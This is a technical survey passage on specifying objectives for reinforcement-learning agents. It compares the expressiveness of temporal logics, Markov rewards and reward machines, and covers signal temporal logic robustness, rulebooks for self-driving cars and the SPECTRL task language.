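A regular language is a set of finite traces that a finite automaton can recognise. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular sets of infinite traces, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes. Neither LTLf nor LTL can count in cycles, so LTLf can't express every regular language and LTL can't express every omega-regular one. For example, neither can require a robot to be at the office on every even-numbered step (0, 2, 4 and so on) while letting it be anywhere, including the office, on the odd ones.

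| Language | Traces | Sets it can describe | "At the office on every even step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf | finite | regular, without cyclic counting | no |
| LDLf, regular expressions, finite automata | finite | all regular | yes |
| LTL | infinite | omega-regular, without cyclic counting | no |
| Deterministic Büchi automata | infinite | some omega-regular, but not F G office | yes |
| Deterministic Rabin automata | infinite | all omega-regular | yes |

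An automaton for the rule that the robot must be at the office on every even step needs one state for even steps, one for odd steps and one for failure. The obvious LTL formula, office ∧ G(office → X X office), is too strict. If the robot is also at the office on step 1, the formula requires it to be there on step 3 and every later odd step.

No other formula works either, as Wolper showed in 1983. Let Tₙ be the trace in which the robot is at the office on every step except step n. This trace obeys the rule exactly when n is odd. But a formula with k "next" operators has the same truth value on every Tₙ with n greater than k. Each "next" removes one step from the front of the trace, which turns Tₙ into Tₙ₋₁, so after k of them the gap is still at a later step. "Until" can depend on steps further ahead, but it can't distinguish these traces either. φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if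 φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. If φ and ψ each have the same value on all these traces, so does φ U ψ. Every formula therefore has the same truth value on some trace that obeys the rule and another that breaks it.

The limit depends on which propositions are available. If a clock in the environment supplies a proposition *even*, the formula G(even → office) requires the agent to be in the office at every even step. The clock has to be part of the environment's state because the labelling function takes only the latest transition as input.

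Few robot tasks need cyclic counting. Shao lists periodic tasks among the things that LTL can specify, which is correct for patrols and for strict alternation between two places. The even-step rule is harder only because it leaves the odd steps free. The table also shows that the languages cannot all be ranked by expressiveness. Of LTL and deterministic Büchi automata, only LTL can express F G office, and only the automata can express the even-step rule.

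### Rankings of policies

An objective ranks policies by giving each one a value, such as an expected return or a satisfaction probability. Requiring only that the right policy rank first is too weak a test of what a language can express. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every stationary deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action.

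In complex environments, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so how a task ranks the other policies also matters. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that captures it. Their counterexample is an "exclusive or", in which the agent should do one thing or the other but not both.

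Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, work through a two-state version, which fits the office well. The robot goes back and forth forever between the kitchen and the office, starting in either with equal probability. Two corridors, north and south, connect the rooms. The engineer wants the robot to walk in a loop, in either direction, instead of returning the way it came. Two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable:

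| From the kitchen | From the office | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| north | south | yes |
| south | north | yes |
| north | north | no |
| south | south | no |

The robot spends half its time in each room, so a policy's value is proportional to the reward for its choice in the kitchen plus the reward for its choice in the office. The loop in the first row must have a higher value than "north both ways". Both policies make the same choice in the kitchen, so going south from the office must give more reward than going north. The loop in the second row must have a higher value than "south both ways", which also makes the same kitchen choice as that loop, so going north from the office must give more reward than going south. No reward can meet both conditions, even if the two loops are allowed to have different values.

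A reward machine can store the last corridor used and give a reward of 1 for choosing the other one. LTL can also express the task, as G(north → X south) ∧ G(south → X north). A third solution uses several Markov rewards, with a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Here, one reward could count trips through the north corridor and the other trips through the south corridor, with a minimum of half the maximum for each. But a robot that chooses a corridor by coin toss in each room also meets both minimums on average, although it often returns through the corridor it just used. Miura's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only deterministic policies.

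If the environment is known, an engineer can check in advance whether a Markov reward can express a given task. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct such a reward or determine that none exists.

### Seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ranking that the other can. They determine whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs, and find no formalism that is both dominant in expressiveness and easy to optimise. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each produce a ranking that the other two can't.

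Reward machines with discounting fail when a tiny change in the policy should make a large difference. Suppose a robot stands beside a decoration, and its policy is to break it with probability α at each step. Under G ¬decoration, the policy has value 1 if α is 0 and value 0 for any positive α. A reward machine could give 1 for every step until the breakage, but with γ = 0.99 the return is 100 when α is 0 and still 99.99 when α is one in a million. Other rewards have the same problem, because a small enough α makes almost no difference to the early steps that dominate a discounted return. So if every positive α had the same value, α = 0 would have to have that value too.

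In a deterministic environment, an LTL formula can only separate success from failure. Suppose a robot can make coffee, make tea or do nothing, and the engineer prefers them in that order. Each policy produces one trace, on which the formula is either true or false, so the formula can't rank all three. A Markov reward can, by giving 1 for coffee, 0 for tea and −1 for doing nothing. In a stochastic environment, satisfaction probabilities can take many values, so LTL can rank many policies.

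Limit-average rewards don't depend on anything that happens only at the start of a run. If two routes lead to a charging station where the robot then stays forever, an engineer can't use limit-average rewards to express a preference for the scenic route. LTL can express this preference as F scenic, and discounted rewards can encode it with a one-time reward for taking that route.

None of the three can express the objective "reach the office with at least 50% probability, and be indifferent beyond that". They all score each run and average the scores. If a successful run scores higher than a failed one, a policy that succeeds half the time gets a lower value than one that always succeeds, but under this objective their values should be equal. To express it, the engineer must apply a function to the average, for instance one that returns 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

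| Ranking wanted | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a loop in either direction | no | yes | yes | no |
| No chance of breakage first, any chance tied last | no | no | yes | yes |
| Coffee, then tea, then nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One early detour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At least 50%, then indifferent | no | no | no | no |

In this table, the first two formalisms use discounting, and the limit average is of a Markov reward.

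More powerful formalisms exist, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those at the top of their hierarchy is tractable in general. One of them applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns of many Markov rewards. It needs one reward for each conceivable transition to reach its full expressive power, or 40,000 for a grid of 100 squares with four actions.

### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

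Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that engineers might want. In the multi-objective family, the agent has several rewards and a rule for combining them, such as maximising the smallest return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, maximising one return once another is high enough, or treating the rewards in strict order of priority. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as the rule, so does a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. None of these four rules is equivalent to a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as when one reward always has the lowest return.

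Suppose the robot serves two departments, and the engineer wants the worse-served one to do as well as possible. Serving only the first gives returns of (10, 0), serving only the second gives (0, 10), dividing its time gives (4, 4) because of the extra travel, and idling gives (0, 0). With positive weights w₁ and w₂ on the two returns, dividing its time beats serving only the first department if 4w₂ > 6w₁, and beats serving only the second if 4w₁ > 6w₂. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Negative weights can, but they make idling better still. With a single Markov reward, the engineer therefore has to accept a fixed exchange rate between the departments.

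In the risk-sensitive family, the engineer would prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this preference with a concave function of the return, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reproduce a transformation of the return other than shifting and rescaling it. With the square root, the agent's choice depends on how much it has already earned. If it has earned nothing, the certain 5 is worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth about 1.66, so it prefers the certain 5. If it has already earned 100, the certain 5 gives √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble gives about 10.27, so it prefers the gamble.

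Modal tasks, the third family, concern what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot's run might be identical in two buildings even though a door back to the start is locked in one of them. An LTL formula over the places the robot visits can't distinguish the two cases. Computation tree logic, a relative of LTL from model checking, can express the requirement as AG EF start because it includes operators for what is possible. An engineer could also label the squares that allow a return, which makes the requirement an ordinary safety formula, but placing the labels requires a map.

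### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Subramani and colleagues cite a recent dispute about it, in which Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising such a signal is enough to drive most natural and artificial intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that several objectives are necessary.

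A more precise version of the question comes from the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over a finite set of whole runs. The preferences must satisfy these axioms:

- They are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture is worse than M.
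- Independence: if L is better than M, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the first mixture better.

Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function scores each run so that preferred lotteries have higher expected scores. The score can depend on the whole run in any way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues report that Pitis (2019), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) and Bowling and colleagues (2022) each guarantee one by adding a slightly different axiom. In all three results, the discount factor may vary from one transition to the next.

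Any such addition must rule out preferences that depend on the past. With Markov rewards, the value of a run is the reward so far plus a discounted value for the rest. As long as the discounts are positive, the past does not affect which of two continuations from a given state is better. The coffee errand breaks this condition, because going straight to the office is right only if the robot already has coffee.

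The coffee errand and the loop are reasonable tasks even though they are inexpressible, and they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They violate only the requirement that the past be irrelevant, and the engineer can meet this requirement by adding memory to the state, as a reward machine does. Risk aversion is similar, except that the memory has to record the running total.

The 50% objective is harder to defend because it violates independence. It ranks success above failure, but if each is mixed half and half with success, the results are certain success and a 50% chance of success, which the objective ranks equally. A robot with this objective has no reason to succeed more than half the time. An engineer who writes such a threshold usually wants the robot to maximise something else once it has met the threshold.

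Strict priority violates continuity. If avoiding breakage always comes before delivering coffee, a robot would give up every delivery to reduce the chance of a breakage from one in a billion to one in two billion. Few engineers want this trade-off, though many write "safety first", which taken literally requires it. Subramani and colleagues also prove that no numerical score for policies can represent such an ordering. Each level of risk would need its own interval of scores containing a different rational number, but there are uncountably many levels of risk and only countably many rational numbers.

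Maximising the smaller return also violates independence, but the case for the axiom is less clear here. The rule ranks serving only the first department equal to serving only the second, but ranks a coin toss between them above either, and many people would call the coin toss fair. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem resembles one by Harsanyi (1955), who showed that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group's and members' preferences all follow expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Anyone who rejects Harsanyi's conclusion as unfair has the same reason to reject a single reward for the two departments.

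Subramani and colleagues question whether there is much to gain from formalisms more expressive than a score for each run, if preferences ought to satisfy continuity and independence. Such scores can already express the objectives that LTL, reward machines and limit averages can.

### Assumptions behind the comparisons

It is therefore misleading to call either LTL or rewards simply more expressive than the other. The results above also depend on assumptions that may not hold in other applications.

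Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. If the state is just the robot's square, no such policy can carry out the coffee errand reliably, so the comparison leaves out the policies for which engineers use reward machines and LTL. If policies may have memory, every proof that one formalism can't express another still holds, but some proofs that one can express another fail. For example, a function of the expected discounted number of times a policy makes each transition can rank stationary policies in any way that a reward machine can. But two policies with memory can make the same transitions equally often in a different order, and a reward machine can reward them differently, while such a function can't.

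The arm-swinging example also relies on a fixed discount factor below 1. If the factor can be exactly 1 until the decoration breaks, a single penalty of 1 for breaking it is enough to rank policies just as G ¬decoration does, because each policy's value is then minus its probability of ever breaking the decoration. Results that favour Markov rewards and results that count against them can both be true, since the former often allow variable discounts and the latter usually don't.

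Expressiveness results also depend on what a specification can refer to. Subramani and colleagues let every transition be an atomic proposition, so their LTL formulas can refer to any of them. If the vocabulary contains only *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*, LTL can't state which corridor the robot should use. Limit-average rewards can also express more when they depend on full transitions instead of only their labels, as they do in the reward machines that capture every omega-regular objective.

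Subramani and colleagues let the engineer choose a different specification for each environment, with full knowledge of its transition probabilities. The optimality-preserving translations of Alur and colleagues must work without that knowledge, but they only have to get the best policies right. A language can therefore meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, in any single environment with finitely many states, some Markov reward makes the best route to the goal optimal, but no discounted reward machine does so for every set of transition probabilities.

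## Degrees of satisfaction in signal temporal logic and ranked rules

Suppose the office robot must stay more than 0.5 m from a ladder in the corridor. A robot that passes at 0.49 m and a robot that knocks the ladder over both break the rule, and an LTL formula is false for both runs. A learner can't tell from this result that the first run was almost right. The result is also unhelpful if the corridor is so narrow that the robot can deliver the coffee or keep its distance but not both, because every available run then violates the specification. Numerical margins of satisfaction measure how close a run came to meeting a rule, and ranked rules specify which rule takes priority when they conflict.

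### Margins instead of verdicts

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a temporal logic with time bounds over real-valued signals, such as distance or speed. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, each proposition compares a function μ of the state with a threshold c and is true if μ(s) ≥ c. STL keeps the number used in this comparison, whereas a labelling function can make the same comparison but then discards the number.

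The temporal operators have time intervals. F_[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some time between a and b from now, and G_[a,b] φ means that it is true throughout that interval. φ U_[a,b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some time in the interval and φ is true until then.

The robustness ρ of a formula is a number that says by how much a run satisfies or violates it. It follows from these rules, where x_t is the state at time t:

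- ρ(μ ≥ c, t) = μ(x_t) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times

"Until" combines the two. Its robustness is found by taking, for each t′ in the interval, the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness up to t′, and then choosing the largest of these values. A run satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative.

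The rule "stay more than 0.5 m from the obstacle for four steps" can be written as G_[0,3](distance > 0.5). If the robot's distances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 m, the margins are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 m, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.1. Errors of less than 0.1 m in the measured distances, even at every step, therefore could not change whether the robot satisfies the rule.

Improving any step other than the worst doesn't change the robustness. The robot could start 5 m away instead of 0.9 m and the robustness would still be 0.1. Raising the 0.6 m distance to 0.8 m increases the robustness only to 0.2, because the step at 0.7 m is then the worst. For "eventually", robustness depends only on the best step. A robot that has 60 steps to reach the office gets no more robustness for arriving at step 5 than at step 60, because robustness measures distance from the threshold, not time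 to spare.

### Sums and averages of margins

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, whereas robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole run. The easiest way to turn margins into a sum is to give the agent each step's margin as its reward, but this can favour a run that violates the rule, because a large margin on one step can outweigh a violation on another. Under an "always" rule, a run with margins of 10 and −1 violates the rule and gets a total reward of 9, while a run with margins of 1 and 1 satisfies it and gets 2.

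Giving the robustness of the complete run as a single reward at the end avoids this, but averaging over runs causes a similar problem. Suppose one policy always passes the ladder at 0.6 m, for a robustness of 0.1. Another passes at 3 m on half of its runs and hits the ladder on the other half, for robustness values of 2.5 and −0.5. The second policy's average is 1, so an agent that maximises expected robustness chooses it, even though it hits the ladder half the time. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses expected robustness only to evaluate policies, not to train them.

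### Smoothing and history

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) shows how to use robustness with Q-learning, which needs a reward at every step that depends only on the current state. It covers formulas with one outer temporal operator, such as G_[0,T] φ, where φ depends on only a limited time ahead.

To make the reward depend only on the state, they redefine the state as the last τ positions, where τ is just long enough to evaluate φ. In one of their tasks, an agent on a grid of 16 squares has to visit each of two regions within every two-step window. Checking this takes three positions, so the 16 states become 676. On the same grid, a nine-step window would need ten positions and about 479 million states.

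To replace the minimum by a sum, they use a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log( e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ) )

With β = 50, the four margins from the ladder example give 0.0999, almost exactly the true minimum. With β = 10 they give 0.056, but every step now affects the result at least slightly. A small improvement at the 0.7 m step raises the result by about 24% of the improvement's size, and one at the worst step by about 64%. Lowering β makes the approximation less accurate, because for n margins it can be too low by up to (log n)/β. With β = 10, four margins of 0.1 give −0.04, even though the run satisfies the rule.

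Since the logarithm doesn't change which of two runs scores higher, Aksaray and colleagues drop it and reward the agent at each step with −e^(−βr) for "always" and e^(βr) for "eventually", where r is the robustness of φ over the recent history. However, dropping the logarithm can change which policy scores higher on average over many runs, and their bound on the learned policy's performance assumes that it can't. For example, with β = 50 and an "eventually" formula, one policy might always reach a robustness of 0.9, while another reaches 1 on one run in a hundred and fails badly on the rest. If only the best step of each run is counted, the unreliable policy gets about 1.5 times as much reward on average, because e^50 is about 148 times e^45.

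In the two-region task, Aksaray and colleagues trained one agent to maximise robustness and another to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, for 2,000 episodes each. The first agent satisfied the formula on 93.6% of test runs and the second on 73.2%, so the second had not found the policy that maximises the probability of satisfaction. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit for nearly succeeding, while the yes-or-no reward leaves the agent searching at random until it succeeds. Another possible cause is that their yes-or-no reward for "always" is close to −1 for each violating step and 0 for every other step, so it measures how many violations there were instead of whether there were any. On an easier task, reaching a region within seven steps, both agents succeeded on at least 99.9% of runs.

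The result is compatible with the objection of Bozkurt and colleagues. Partial credit can help an agent find satisfying behaviour, even though expected robustness can rank a less reliable policy above a more reliable one when used as the final objective.

Bozkurt and colleagues replace the stored positions with a more compact memory. If the robot must visit region A at least once in every five seconds, each moment starts a new obligation to reach A within five seconds. Their reward machine keeps a list of open obligations, with a clock for each, and bases the rewards on whether the run meets them. Any policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, the learned policies satisfied long specifications more often than policies trained on robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*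 (2026) also aims to cover all of STL, with a reward based on "spatiotemporal tubes", regions of space that change over time.

Planning is another way around the problem. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to choose actions that best satisfy the formula over a finite horizon. A planner can score a whole predicted run, so it doesn't need a separate reward for each step, but errors in the learned model accumulate over long runs.

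### Formulas without deadlines, and rewards before the end

The time bounds in STL can be a nuisance. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, give the example of a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge. The designer cares that the robot opens the door, places the beer and closes the door, but has no particular deadline for each step, and a badly chosen one could make the task impossible for the robot's motors. Their truncated linear temporal logic keeps the robustness rules, makes time bounds optional, and evaluates formulas over finite runs of any length. (Some versions of STL, including the one that Bozkurt and colleagues use, allow infinite intervals.)

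Li and colleagues give the agent the robustness of the whole episode as a single reward at the end. They tested this on a physical two-armed Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. They removed the toaster during training so that the arm could pass through the space where it would be and receive a penalty that grew with depth. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward did not learn when to open the gripper, though it was not feasible to search exhaustively for better weights in that reward on a physical robot.

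With a minimum over several requirements, the agent always works on the one it satisfies least. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but taking the minimum also makes the reward sensitive to units. Their gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while a typical distance is a fraction of a metre. If the gripper is 40 units from its target and the hand is 0.2 m short of the slot, the robustness is −40, and moving the hand closer doesn't raise it. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand. Liao, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*, counts this tuning as a drawback of the method. Although the designer no longer chooses weights for a sum, they still have to decide how many centimetres are as bad as one unit of gripper position.

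*Structured Reward Functions using STL* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) gives rewards before the end of the episode by computing robustness over partial runs, and its method works with any learning algorithm. The agent gets feedback sooner, but when these rewards are added up, a large margin in one part of the run can again offset a violation in another. At the extreme, where each partial run is a single step and the rule is "always", the total is the sum of the margins, which is higher for margins of 10 and −1 than for 1 and 1.

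### A comparison on five simulated robots

Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, argue that the main obstacle is that STL formulas leave times open. F_[0,160] A ∧ F_[0,160] B requires the robot to reach A and B within 160 steps, in either order. Fixing the times, for instance A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals. In their method, one component proposes times, and a policy takes those times as input and learns to meet them. The policy's estimate of its future reward guides the choice of times.

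They tested it on a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged "ant", with ten STL tasks for each and seven training runs per task. The alternatives included Aksaray and colleagues' method and a recurrent network with robustness as its reward. They gave each alternative ten attempts at every test and kept the one with the highest robustness, but gave the new method only one attempt.

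On the moving point, the new method succeeded in 87.5% of tests and Aksaray and colleagues' method in 84.1%. The gap was much larger on the complex robots. The new method succeeded in 86.5% of tests on the quadrotor and 61.6% on the ant, where most of the alternatives stayed below 10%.

Meng and colleagues also trained the moving-point agent with different parts of the reward:

| Reward | Success rate |
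|---|---|
| Robustness at the end only | 11.7% |
| + penalty for breaking a constraint | 46.9% |
| + constraint penalty and bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| + constraint penalty and distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| All of these, with a bonus for success | 89.0% |

Robustness alone was therefore a poor training signal, even on the simplest robot. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the agent for getting closer to its current subgoal. With the constraint and distance rewards, removing the agent's memory of which subgoals and constraints it had met cut success from 84.6% to 47.5%, and also removing the time from the state cut it to 11.4%.

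The final reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.5 for distance, 20 for progress and 20 for success. Meng and colleagues set the constraint penalty at 3 for three of the robots, 3.5 for the wheeled one and 1.5 for the ant. The method thus again relies on hand-chosen weights to train the agent, although the formula still determines which runs count as successes. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and it doesn't handle "or" or "always eventually". Meng and colleagues tested it on formulas with at most five open times.

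### When a car has to break a rule

Margins alone don't resolve conflicts well. Suppose a self-driving car is too close to an obstacle to stop. It can stay in its lane and clip the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The specification forbids collisions and also forbids crossing the line, so both paths violate it:

| Path | Overlap with the obstacle | Distance over the line |
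|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1.2 m |

The robustness of the whole specification is −0.3 for staying in the lane and −1.2 for crossing, so a car that maximises it stays in the lane and hits the obstacle. An engineer could instead multiply the overlap by a weight and add the two violations. Crossing then scores better if the weight is above 4, but if the car would overlap the obstacle by only 0.1 m, the weight has to be above 12.

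Minimum-violation planning instead ranks the rules and looks for the path that breaks the important ones least. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a general version at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In their version, a rule is a function that assigns each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. Unlike robustness, this score doesn't measure the margin by which an outcome complies. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a ranking that may contain ties and leave some pairs unranked.

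The ranking of rules determines a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates a higher-ranked rule less. In the example, the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Crossing is at least as good as staying because it violates only the line rule more, and it violates the collision rule less. Staying is not at least as good as crossing because it violates the collision rule more, and no rule ranks above that one. The car therefore crosses the line, whether staying would make it clip the obstacle by 0.3 m or 0.1 m.

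How a rule measures violations matters once the car has to break it. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit whose violation is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. A car that has to speed for one second can then speed for ten minutes without increasing its violation. They suggest measuring the time above the limit instead, possibly multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can.

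### Who ranks the rules

Now suppose there is an oncoming car in the other lane. Both paths end in a collision, but the self-driving car would be at fault only if it crossed the line. Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook can separate collisions the car causes from those a third party causes, and give higher priority to avoiding the ones it causes. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. By the definition, it would also accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault in order to avoid the lightest scrape that was its own. Many people would object to that ranking, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it to a ranking by harm.

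Censi and colleagues suggest that nationwide regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities, and developers should fill in what it leaves open. A rulebook allows this because it can leave some rules incomparable, with no ranking between them. In one of their examples, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or leave the lane and pass with plenty of room. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest but leaves "keep in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" incomparable, so both ways of passing are better than stopping, and neither is better than the other. A developer can later rank lane-keeping higher, so that the car squeezes past, or clearance higher, so that it leaves the lane.

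A manufacturer can change a regulator's rulebook by ranking two incomparable rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a rule below all the others. These changes provably never reverse an existing strict preference between outcomes, so a regulator can publish an incomplete rulebook and know that a manufacturer's additions won't overturn its decisions. The guarantee doesn't cover inserting a forgotten rule near the top. The choices left to developers can also be important. For example, how closely a car may pass an obstacle affects anyone standing behind the obstacle.

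A single numerical reward ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, so an agent that learns from one can't treat them as incomparable. If the rules leave two outcomes unranked, someone has to decide how they compare, or accept a default, before training. *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar et al., 2021) proposes a systematic way to shape a reward from a partially ordered set of STL rules, with a new measure of satisfaction that evaluates each requirement separately.

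### The cost of strict priority

A rulebook that ranks every rule above or below every other orders outcomes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better. Kazemi and colleagues rank an ordinary reward below their formula in this way. All the policies that satisfy the formula tie on it, so the reward still determines the choice among many policies.

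Ties are much rarer when violations are continuous quantities. Suppose the car can't avoid the obstacle, and one path overlaps it by 0.300 m while another overlaps it by 0.299 m but also runs along the pavement for 50 m. If the collision rule ranks above the rule against driving on the pavement, the car has to take the second path to reduce the overlap by a millimetre, because even the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. This does no harm when the car can comply fully with the higher rule, since all compliant paths tie with a violation of exactly zero. But if the rule measures the probability of a collision, which is never quite zero on a real road, paths will rarely tie and the lower rules will almost never affect the choice.

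An engineer can reduce this effect by rounding. If the collision rule counts overlap only in steps of 0.1 m, the two paths tie and the car stays off the pavement. But two overlaps on either side of a rounding boundary still differ by a whole step, however close they are.

Rounding also lets weights reproduce the ranking. If overlap comes in steps of 0.1 m and no path goes more than 5 m over the line, a penalty of just over 50 per metre of overlap, against 1 per metre over the line, always puts collisions first. The weights grow quickly with more rules. With five ranked rules that each have 50 possible levels of violation above zero, the highest-ranked rule needs a weight over 6 million times that of the lowest-ranked, which may then have little influence on what the agent learns.

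When outcomes are uncertain, weights also allow trade-offs between the rules, which strict priority does not. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 0.3 m overlap, and that crossing the line by 1.2 m removes that risk. Under strict priority on expected violations, the car crosses. With a weight of 50 on overlap, the expected penalty is 0.015 for staying in the lane and 1.2 for crossing, so the car stays.

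## Languages built from subtasks, and policies that take a specification as input

The truncated temporal logic of Li and colleagues turns a whole formula into one robustness value, but it gives the agent no memory of which steps it has finished. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a language around those steps, because people who assign a task usually have a sequence of actions in mind. The language, SPECTRL, reads like a short program and has four constructs:

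- achieve b: reach a state in which b is true.
- φ ensuring b: satisfy φ, with b true at every step.
- φ₁; φ₂: satisfy φ₁, then φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: satisfy at least one of the two.

Here b is a condition on the current state, built from atomic predicates with "and" and "or". The grammar has no "not", so a prohibition needs a predicate of its own, such as *clear* for "not on a decoration". The coffee errand becomes

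(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring clear

If the engineer bracketed only the second subtask, as in `achieve coffee; (achieve office ensuring clear)`, the robot could trample decorations on its way to the coffee machine.

Under the definition in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), an infinite run satisfies a SPECTRL specification if one of its prefixes does. The robot may therefore step on decorations after delivering the coffee, as in the four-state automaton. The definition also puts every SPECTRL specification in the guarantee class, so none can require the robot to patrol forever or to answer every request. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) includes a proof that SPECTRL can express every finitary specification, but the construction spells out traces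 one step at a time, and with three propositions there are about a billion possible traces of ten steps.

### A monitor with registers

The SPECTRL compiler turns a specification into a task monitor, a finite automaton with real-valued registers. For the coffee errand, the monitor's states track whether the robot has no coffee, has coffee or has finished. One register records how close the robot came to the coffee machine, another how close it came to the office, and a third its smallest distance from any decoration so far.

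The registers store margins like those in signal temporal logic. For a place the robot must reach, the margin is 1 minus the distance, so the robot has reached the machine once it is within 1 m. For a place it must avoid, the margin is the distance. The reward for a completed run is the smallest register value. If the robot gets within 0.3 m of the machine and 0.2 m of the office and comes no closer than 0.4 m to a decoration, the registers hold 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, and the reward is 0.4.

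The policy also chooses when the monitor moves to its next state. A robot 0.9 m from the machine could count the coffee as collected, but this would cap its reward at 0.1, so it may do better to move closer first.

A finite reward machine cannot store such distances, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out. But the registers affect only the size of the reward, and a finite automaton that reads the predicates can still decide whether a run satisfies the specification. By contrast, the stack of a pushdown reward machine and the counters of a counting reward automaton let them recognise tasks that no finite automaton can, such as returning by exactly the same route. Policy sketches, an earlier design from 2017, specify less than SPECTRL does. A sketch lists subtask names in order but does not define them, so the designer has to supply the rewards separately.

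An unfinished run also needs a reward, or the robot would learn nothing until its first delivery. Let d be the number of stages that the run completed, D the number in the whole task, and c the closest that the robot came to completing the next stage. The compiler also needs a bound C on the size of c and a lower bound L on the reward for a completed run. The unfinished run gets

c + 2C(d − D) + L

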